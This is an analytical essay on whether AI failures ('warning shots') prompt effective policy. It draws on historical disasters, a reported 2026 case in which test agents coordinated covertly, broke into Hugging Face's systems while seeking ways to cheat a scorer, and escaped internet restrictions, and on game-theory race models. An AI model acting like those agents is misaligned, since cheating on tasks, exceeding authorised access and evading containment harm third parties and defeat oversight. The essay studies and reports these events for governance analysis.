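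Readers raised other objections. One listed cases in which governments had acted strongly, sometimes before any harm occurred: the response to the September 11 attacks, Y2K computer bug repairs, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have. Another reader pointed out that reforms often take years. In the United States, the law that lets the Medicare health programme negotiate drug prices followed an eight-year campaign that cost $100 million.

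How much the test proves depends on whether gain-of-function research was the easy case. A small field is easy to ban if politicians care about it, but its size also gives them little reason to care. Since nobody could establish whether a laboratory had caused the pandemic, defenders of the research never had to answer for a proven accident. An AI failure with a clear cause would be a fairer test. This objection doesn't undermine Soares's strongest point, that an enormous shock did not by itself produce a cheap preventive measure aimed at a plausible cause.

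### What preparation could change

If shocks do not reliably produce good policy, the response to them may depend on plans made beforehand. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some members of the US government already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and the attacks gave them an opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban research on superintelligence, but only if people in governments were ready to act.

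A crisis gives anyone with a proposal ready a chance to push for it, whether or not it deals with the cause. If a terrorist used AI to create a biological weapon, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI companies might demand freedom to build a better AI for defence against pandemics.

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. They favour an eventual halt, but they separate the ability to halt from the decision to do so, and argue that even people who doubt the alignment problem should want the ability. Their research questions include how companies and governments should respond to an AI emergency to limit the immediate harm and learn the right lessons.

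Grace proposes smaller remedies. Researchers could choose measurable warning signs now and get authorities to agree on what precautions will follow. A company could appoint something like a fire warden, with the power to make staff set a project aside. People who write such rules long before an emergency do not look frightened, and those who later take precautions can say they are only following the rules.

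People who have planned a response to a warning shot have a motive to exaggerate weak evidence, and each false alarm makes them less credible. Good plans may also go unused. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then suffered heavy losses from COVID-19. Having a plan is therefore less important than giving someone the authority and incentive to carry it out.

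### Eight criteria for an effective warning

In 2026, researchers who support an immediate halt to frontier AI development set out eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action.

1. Likely: the event is plausible on what people know now.
2. Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent the larger catastrophe.
3. Visceral: people notice it and it makes an impression on them.
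4. Sudden: the harm arrives quickly enough to create a shared moment, before people get used to it.
5. Unexpected: the audience sees something that it had not predicted, and has to reconsider its beliefs.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI played a material part, whether or not it did.
7. Causing backlash: people become hostile to further AI development instead of wanting more of it.
8. With a response available: a worked-out policy exists and has well-placed supporters.

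The researchers applied the first seven to several kinds of event, leaving out the eighth because it depends little on which event occurs. The table summarizes the case for and against two of them, based largely on the researchers' own reasoning.

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible: AI already widens the group of people who could develop dangerous pathogens | Very plausible: AI agents already carry out intrusions |
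| Timely | Doubtful: a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continued | Plausible: small attacks have come early |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if a service that people depend on fails |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful: people may get used to frequent attacks |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful: experts and films have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful: the pathogen may carry no trace of AI assistance | Fairly likely: investigators can recognise the speed of an AI agent |
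| Causing backlash | Unlikely: AI would also help to fight the disease | Doubtful: companies would promote AI for defence |

If someone used an AI to help cause a pandemic, the first serious problem would be tracing the pandemic to the AI. The company that runs the model might find the relevant conversations in its records, but it might not have kept them, or might prefer to conceal the misuse. A careful attacker could also spread the work across several accounts or use a model that no company monitors.

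Two earlier incidents suggest that a cyberattack makes more of an impression when it disrupts many people's daily lives. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the systems that control the pipeline, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol. This attack was less sophisticated than the one in Ukraine and did no physical damage, but it affected many more people.

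Several of these judgements are debatable. People may attribute a pandemic to AI more readily than the table suggests, because the criterion concerns what people believe, and many people believe without proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. But unproven beliefs tend to divide people, so a suspected link to AI might meet the criterion and still leave governments arguing for years.

Doubts that cyberattacks are surprising or sudden enough to prompt action may also be too strong. Security experts had long warned about ransomware, and smaller attacks had occurred for years, but the Colonial Pipeline attack still surprised drivers. Within three weeks, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to the government, though the order did not extend to other industries.

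The framework depends on its creators' view of alignment, most clearly in its backlash criterion. They think superintelligence would kill everyone, so they count a response as effective only if it restrains AI development. Someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard would also count stricter testing, better security or new liability rules, none of which requires hostility to AI. On that view, a cyberattack that prompted companies to secure their models would have been a useful warning, even if it increased demand for defensive AI.

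The number of criteria also affects how pessimistic the framework looks. If an event has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 6% chance of meeting all eight (0.7⁸). But there may be many events, and with ten independent ones, the chance that at least one meets all eight is about 45%. Neither assumption of independence is realistic. An event that kills many people is likely to be both visceral and sudden, which raises the 6%. Repeated events also make later ones less surprising, which lowers the 45%. The researchers acknowledge that many smaller steps, including imperfect policies, might lead to effective governance without any single decisive warning.

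### Three earlier warnings

Historical cases offer a better test than imagined ones, as long as different aspects of the response are measured separately. Four useful measures are how much people changed, how quickly they responded, how long the changes lasted, and how well the changes addressed the danger that the warning revealed.

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The containment building held and the plant released little radiation. Two weeks later, President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. Its October report criticised the operators' training, the design of the control room and the attitudes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

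The response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was large, fast and lasting. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences until early 1980, then required better training, improved control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding areas. These rules dealt with the causes that investigators had found. By December 1979, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects plants and shares the lessons of accidents. Critics can argue that the rules also made reactors more expensive and that coal, which kills more people, replaced some of the nuclear power that was never built. But utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident, so the rules were not the only cause of the decline in nuclear construction.

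In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the cooling before they noticed the valve. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send its customers clearer instructions, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry ignored the milder failure at Davis-Besse but responded to the more serious accident.

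This case is a partial counterexample to the law of continued failure. The commission found serious faults in the regulator and the industry, and both improved. Yudkowsky could answer that they were already fairly close to competent, as he and Soares say about NASA. He could point out that the reactor had a containment building and that engineers could work out what had gone wrong.

The US pause on gain-of-function research followed a much smaller scare. The government's earlier policy traced back to 2011 and covered only influenza (Evans and Muldoon, 2021). In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the government paused federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful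 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021).

The response was fast but modest, because the pause covered only federal funding for selected research. It lasted just over three years, until the government lifted it in December 2017, the date given by the economics site Econlib, and instead required the health department to weigh the risks and benefits of such research. According to the Bulletin, later inquiries into the origins of COVID-19 revealed weaknesses in both the earlier and the current oversight.

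Whether the pause targeted the right research is harder to judge. The anthrax and smallpox accidents involved lapses in ordinary safety procedures, and no gain-of-function experiment caused them. The government nevertheless paused gain-of-function research, which was more dangerous and which the accidents had brought to people's attention. Scientists such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had been warning about that research for years, so a proposal and its advocates were ready when the accidents happened. This preparation gave the government something specific to pause, but it did not make the pause last.

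The COVID-19 pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments mounted an enormous emergency response. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments did much less to prepare for the next pandemic. Readers who discussed Soares's argument noted that President Biden's Build Back Better plan included about $30 billion for preparedness, but that this money had been dropped by the time Congress passed a smaller law. One reader thought that a few smaller sums had survived. Governments also did surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater for new diseases or improve the filtering of indoor air.

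International action was slow. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began. They put off negotiating a central part, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines, and the United States had already withdrawn from the talks. It is too early to say how long the agreement will last or whether it will change much.

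The response also dealt poorly with the possibility that research had caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that gain-of-function research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and that the issue had become so political that it might now be harder to solve. They acknowledged that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research. In May 2025, President Trump had ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Soares's verdict of "approximately nothing" therefore no longer holds for the United States, although the order came five years after the warning and a later president could reverse it.

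The number of deaths does not explain these differences. Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident itself, yet it led to lasting reform, while COVID-19 killed millions and led to little lasting prevention. A more plausible explanation is that the nuclear accident had an agreed cause, a regulator that could withhold licences, and an industry whose members all stood to lose from another accident. None of this held for COVID-19. The 2014 pause was backed by the power to withhold money but lacked the other two advantages. Three cases, all mainly from the United States, are too few to settle the matter. But they count against a response function in which competence rises simply with the amount of visible harm, because a society can spend heavily on a current disaster and be hardly any better at preventing the next one.

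## What companies and governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and again in September when another agent got around its restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July attack as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The attack is a fairer test of how institutions respond to AI failures than the COVID-19 pandemic, because nobody disputed its cause. It also did the public little harm, so anyone who acted on it was responding mainly to what it implied about more capable systems.

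### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its released products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

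METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

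Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to cheat and soon worked out the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their results.

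Between July 11 and July 13, agents entered Hugging Face's live systems and took passwords and keys, some internal data and four private collections of code. Some noted in their reasoning that this went beyond their task but carried on, while others refused to take part. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on July 19, connected it to the breach the next day, and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

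### The signs OpenAI missed

The behaviour had started two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that, during training on May 12, left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around then, but the leaders who handled the later security problem did not know how significant these events were.

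On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an internal system as a message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed that system. OpenAI took the system offline and repaired the flaws it had found. It resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

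Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. These signs appeared well before the attack but did not change the beliefs of the people who could have stopped the tests. Much the same happened at the Davis-Besse reactor before Three Mile Island. OpenAI was monitoring its models' reasoning on many training runs, but not on these tests. It later estimated that the improved monitoring in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

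OpenAI acted on at least one milder warning. On July 20, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that its pre-release tests had not caught. The company had suspended internal access to the model and designed new tests based on the failures. A mild warning could lead to a halt at OpenAI, but this depended on who saw it and how they interpreted it.

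### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19, the day it noticed the suspicious activity. It then suspended the use of its leading models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and restored this work gradually. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had taken the larger step of stopping reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

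Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and testing continued during the pause, while the largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, 39 days after it had linked its agents to the breach.

Other changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It estimated that monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitoring system raised its most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and began training models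 to stop safely when a task was impossible.

OpenAI gave the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was Astra, a then-unreleased model that had no part in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

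The delay was short. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later but reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to ask an outside chatbot questions. It was trying to complete a search task and did no reported damage. The response was still broader than in July. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was fixed and tested its defences further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

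The public learned of this pause around September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents. Over the summer, its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites, and in one case had reposted public information elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connects the pause with those incidents, but OpenAI said it paused because of the escape on September 20. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

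A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This decision kept a product off the market, whereas the pauses had mostly delayed work inside the company.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its second pause and resumed training on October 1, which it disclosed on October 23. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That implies a start date of September 20, so OpenAI appears to have counted from the escape. It extended the pause to other models only later, so some of its work may have stopped for less time.

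Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and moved training into environments with no live internet connection, a change described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. On November 18, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it presented isolation and monitoring as parts of its normal process from training to release, so its stated policy kept these safeguards after both pauses.

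### Anthropic and the language of pacing

Anthropic had once made a stronger promise than OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was concerned about what would happen if one developer paused to improve its safety measures and the others did not.

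Anthropic weakened the promise because of what its rivals might do, at a time when AI systems were becoming more capable and no public failure had shown the promise to be unnecessary. That timing makes the change useful evidence of competitive pressure. The change removed a rule that would have applied whether or not other companies slowed down. A defender could reply that a promise nobody expects a company to keep adds little to safety, and that the new policy also required regular reports on risk.

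At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed failures of its own. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests in which someone had accidentally given them an internet connection. On August 14, it published a 186-page report and argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's pause four days later and points out that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

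Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses differed less than they appeared to. In an August 31 post, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It still maintained that its most capable models did not require a pause. OpenAI had kept much of its research running, and Axios observed in August that neither company was stopping.

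By then, people from across the leading companies had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing" is a milder word than "pausing", and people can agree to it without agreeing on how long anyone should wait. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defined it more exactly, arguing that companies should take as long as they needed to meet reasonable safety standards instead of accepting a fixed delay.

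Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase in a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the speed of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Amodei made no such unilateral commitment on speed. This is consistent with the change in February, since a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind but could lose its position by slowing down alone.

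### What governments did

The US government had several ways to respond, but it mostly relied on the companies to do so. President Trump thought fears about AI were overblown. In late September, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

Trump had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. The US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Trump thus accepted that AI could cause international incidents but refused to slow its development, which exchanging information does not require either country to do.

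On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, the companies would adopt internal controls, submit to audits and have their boards oversee safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more sceptical and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

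The accord had no legal force, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that an independent committee of each company's board would "aim" to review compliance by the January date. The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face.

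The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had more power to compel the companies. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to that disclosure. The attack may still have given the investigators more to examine.

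The main state laws also predate the incidents. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the legislature first passed it in June 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing, where OpenAI's own safeguards had failed. *Pacing our model development*, by OpenAI, describes the request.

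### How large, how fast and how lasting

The table compares the new measures by size, speed, persistence and aim, the same four criteria used for the historical warnings. It leaves out the FTC investigation and the state laws because they began before the attack became public.

| Response | Size | Speed | Persistence | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on models for release; smaller runs continued | Tests began to stop on the day of the alert; new rules followed within a month | Largest run restarted on August 28; monitoring and isolation rules remained | Close: isolation, monitoring and safer behaviour on impossible tasks |
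| OpenAI's second pause | All training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Affected run stopped within hours of the alert; wider pause within about five days | Training resumed on October 1, but not for the model that escaped | Close on internet access; less clear on why the agent tried to escape |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One product | Before release | No end date announced with the decision | Close: the model had exceeded its authorised scope |
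| Anthropic's halts | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Disclosed a month after its incidents became public | Several weeks for the training environments | Close: the settings most likely to produce such incidents |
| US–China channel | Exchange of information | Nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | Too new to judge | Partial: helps with incidents that have already happened |
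| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Partial: controls and audits, but no limit on speed |

Company measures took days or weeks. The accord took ten weeks to sign, and if the companies meet the December deadline, their auditors will be in place about 23 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislation is much slower. New York's law will take effect more than 18 months after it first passed, not counting the time spent writing it. On the same timetable, a law passed on the day of OpenAI's disclosure would take effect in February 2028.

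AI capabilities can change a great deal before a law takes effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability. About seven months later, on September 1, it rated Astra "Critical". On New York's timetable, a law passed in response to the February model would not have taken effect until nearly a year after the Critical rating.

A law already in force has no such lag, so a slow legislature can still be ready for the next failure, but only if it anticipates what kind of failure that will be. California had a law in place six months before the attack, but OpenAI still thought a new requirement was needed for the part of development where the attack began.

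The companies' response times also depend on the starting date used. OpenAI began stopping the tests less than a day after it noticed suspicious activity on July 19. But one of its teams had seen the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, and the company took nearly eight weeks from then to recognise the danger. The attack took place during those weeks.

### Did the failures make companies more careful?

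The best evidence that the incidents changed how companies respond to warnings is the difference between OpenAI's behaviour in June and September. In June, staff learned that agents were misusing an internal system during a test and let the test continue. In September, after an agent sent a few questions to a chatbot, OpenAI halted work on all its most capable models and abandoned the model involved. The September event was no more harmful than what staff had seen in June, but the response was far stronger. The company had become more sensitive to warnings, most likely because of the attack in July.

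The measures also required OpenAI to delay its research, move staff to security and alignment, and accept the expense of monitoring. The company could have done less if it had only wanted to look responsible.

Both pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them. Toner's view is that a short pause is fine if the company has done the necessary work, but OpenAI seems not to have done enough during the first one. It restarted its largest run on August 28, and an agent got past its internet restrictions 23 days later. The new emergency procedure did not work well either. Under the rules announced in August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in the most serious cases. In September, the run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to, staff were confused about whether it should stop, and they ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the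 alert.

Outsiders cannot yet confirm that later repairs worked better. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this. METR's earlier investigation of the attack covered what the agents did but not OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence.

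Astra's cyber capabilities may explain part of OpenAI's caution, since they would probably have led the company to add safeguards even if its agents had never attacked anyone. But the timing suggests that the attack prompted the research restrictions, which OpenAI imposed immediately afterward, before it announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also later described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. The delay to Astra's release is harder to attribute to the attack, because OpenAI said it was due to the model's capabilities.

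Both companies were also preparing to go public. This could make them more careful, because another breach might frighten investors, or less careful, because a delayed product might frighten them too. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other people who had worked on safety or ethics had also recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause. If he was right, the failures made OpenAI more careful partly because its employees could leave.

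The rise in caution may also be a partial return to earlier levels. In February, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause when it had no public failure to respond to, and in August it responded by defending its existing safeguards. A comparison that begins in July misses the February change. Neither Anthropic's halts nor Amodei's essay restored the old commitment to stop regardless of what competitors did.

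Most of the new measures improved institutional competence by making it harder for a misaligned model to do damage, but they did not make models easier to align. In the September escape, OpenAI found that its training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly, and the agent had tried to escape anyway. Better isolation also makes it harder to judge whether alignment has improved. If OpenAI's agents reach the internet less often in 2027, the reason could be that fewer try or that fewer succeed, and distinguishing the two would require records of failed attempts.

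## Why greater danger can fail to slow a race

OpenAI and Anthropic became more careful after the incidents of 2026, but neither promised to slow down while a rival kept going. A developer in a race gives up safety for speed because finishing first brings a larger reward. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, may explain why such a developer could fully understand a danger and still not slow down.

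### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this problem, which many later papers extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

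A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a team can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard the AI will be to build. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between winning and watching an equally safe rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever this team wins, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

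s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

At this level of safety, no team can do better by changing only its own safety, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%.

If the maximum capability µ is large, teams differ greatly in skill and gain little by skimping on safety. If it is small, a weak team can win by taking risks. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so harder alignment lowers µ. In the two-team example, doubling the difficulty of making the AI fully safe lowers µ from 2 to 1 and raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%. Teams take fewer precautions when the problem requires more, so the response function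 has a negative slope.

Whether greater danger speeds up this race depends on the kind of danger. Teams become more reckless when safety requires a greater sacrifice, but more careful when disasters become more destructive and nothing else changes. Enmity (*e*) measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster, so a worse disaster lowers *e*, and teams with lower enmity take more care.

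### Knowing how strong rivals are

In the paper's model, if each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't need to. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team takes as much care as it can without letting the second team overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

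The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas for the three cases.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Whether knowing both is safer than knowing only their own depends on the circumstances. The danger comes from close races if teams know both, and from races in which every team is weak if they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing both can be safer when enmity and µ are both low, as in the third row.

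Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later studied a similar race between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but gives them more reason to cut corners if they learn they are close. A state may also race because it wrongly believes it is behind, and open information can prevent this.

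This matters for warning shots because a failure can reveal capability as well as danger. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, competitors learned both that its AI systems misbehaved and what they could do. In these models of a race, learning about a rival's capabilities could make a competitor race harder or give up, depending on how far behind it finds it is.

### Why a shared loss cancels out

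Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026, examines a starker choice. Two players are close to building AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it or let the other go first. Let *V* be the value of the AGI if it is aligned, *p* the chance that it is aligned, *I* the leader's cost of deploying it and *S* the share of the value that goes to the follower. If the AGI is misaligned, each player suffers a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are

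leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both, so it cancels out. What remains is (1 − 2S)pV > I, which gives the racing threshold:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)p).

The size of the catastrophe is not in this formula. It does appear in the break-even threshold, the value at which the leader's own expected payoff becomes positive:

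V > (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p).

Suppose that the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10 and the chance of alignment is 50%.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Racing threshold | Break-even threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,000 |

If the value of the AGI lies between the two thresholds, players deploy it even though they expect to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". At V = 60 and D = 100, the leader expects a payoff of −30 and the follower −50. Both would get 0 if neither deployed, but each would rather lead and get −30 than follow and get −50. At D = 1,000, the payoffs fall to −480 and −500, but leading is still better by 20.

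The gap (the break-even threshold minus the racing threshold) grows with *D*. The paper's third proposition subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, so its sign is wrong, but the formulas support its conclusion that a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike usually avoids a nuclear war, so the worse the war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AGI race, a player who holds back still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it, so waiting gives up the prize without making the player any safer.

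### What a warning can reveal

Tan concludes from this result that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. His equations support a narrower conclusion, because a warning shot can change a player's beliefs about three quantities.

If a failure shows only that a catastrophe would be worse than people thought, *D* rises and the racing threshold stays at 20. Players may be more frightened, but the comparison between leading and following doesn't change.

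If a failure shows that alignment is harder than people thought, *p*, the chance of alignment, falls, and this slows the race. When *p* falls from 50% to 25%, the racing threshold doubles from 20 to 40, because a player bears the same deployment cost for a smaller chance of the prize. But the race slows far too little for the danger. At D = 100, the same news raises the break-even threshold from 120 to 340, so the suicide region becomes three times as wide. The slowing also almost disappears if the prize is large. If AGI is worth 1,000 and costs 10 to deploy, a player will race unless the chance of alignment is below 1%.

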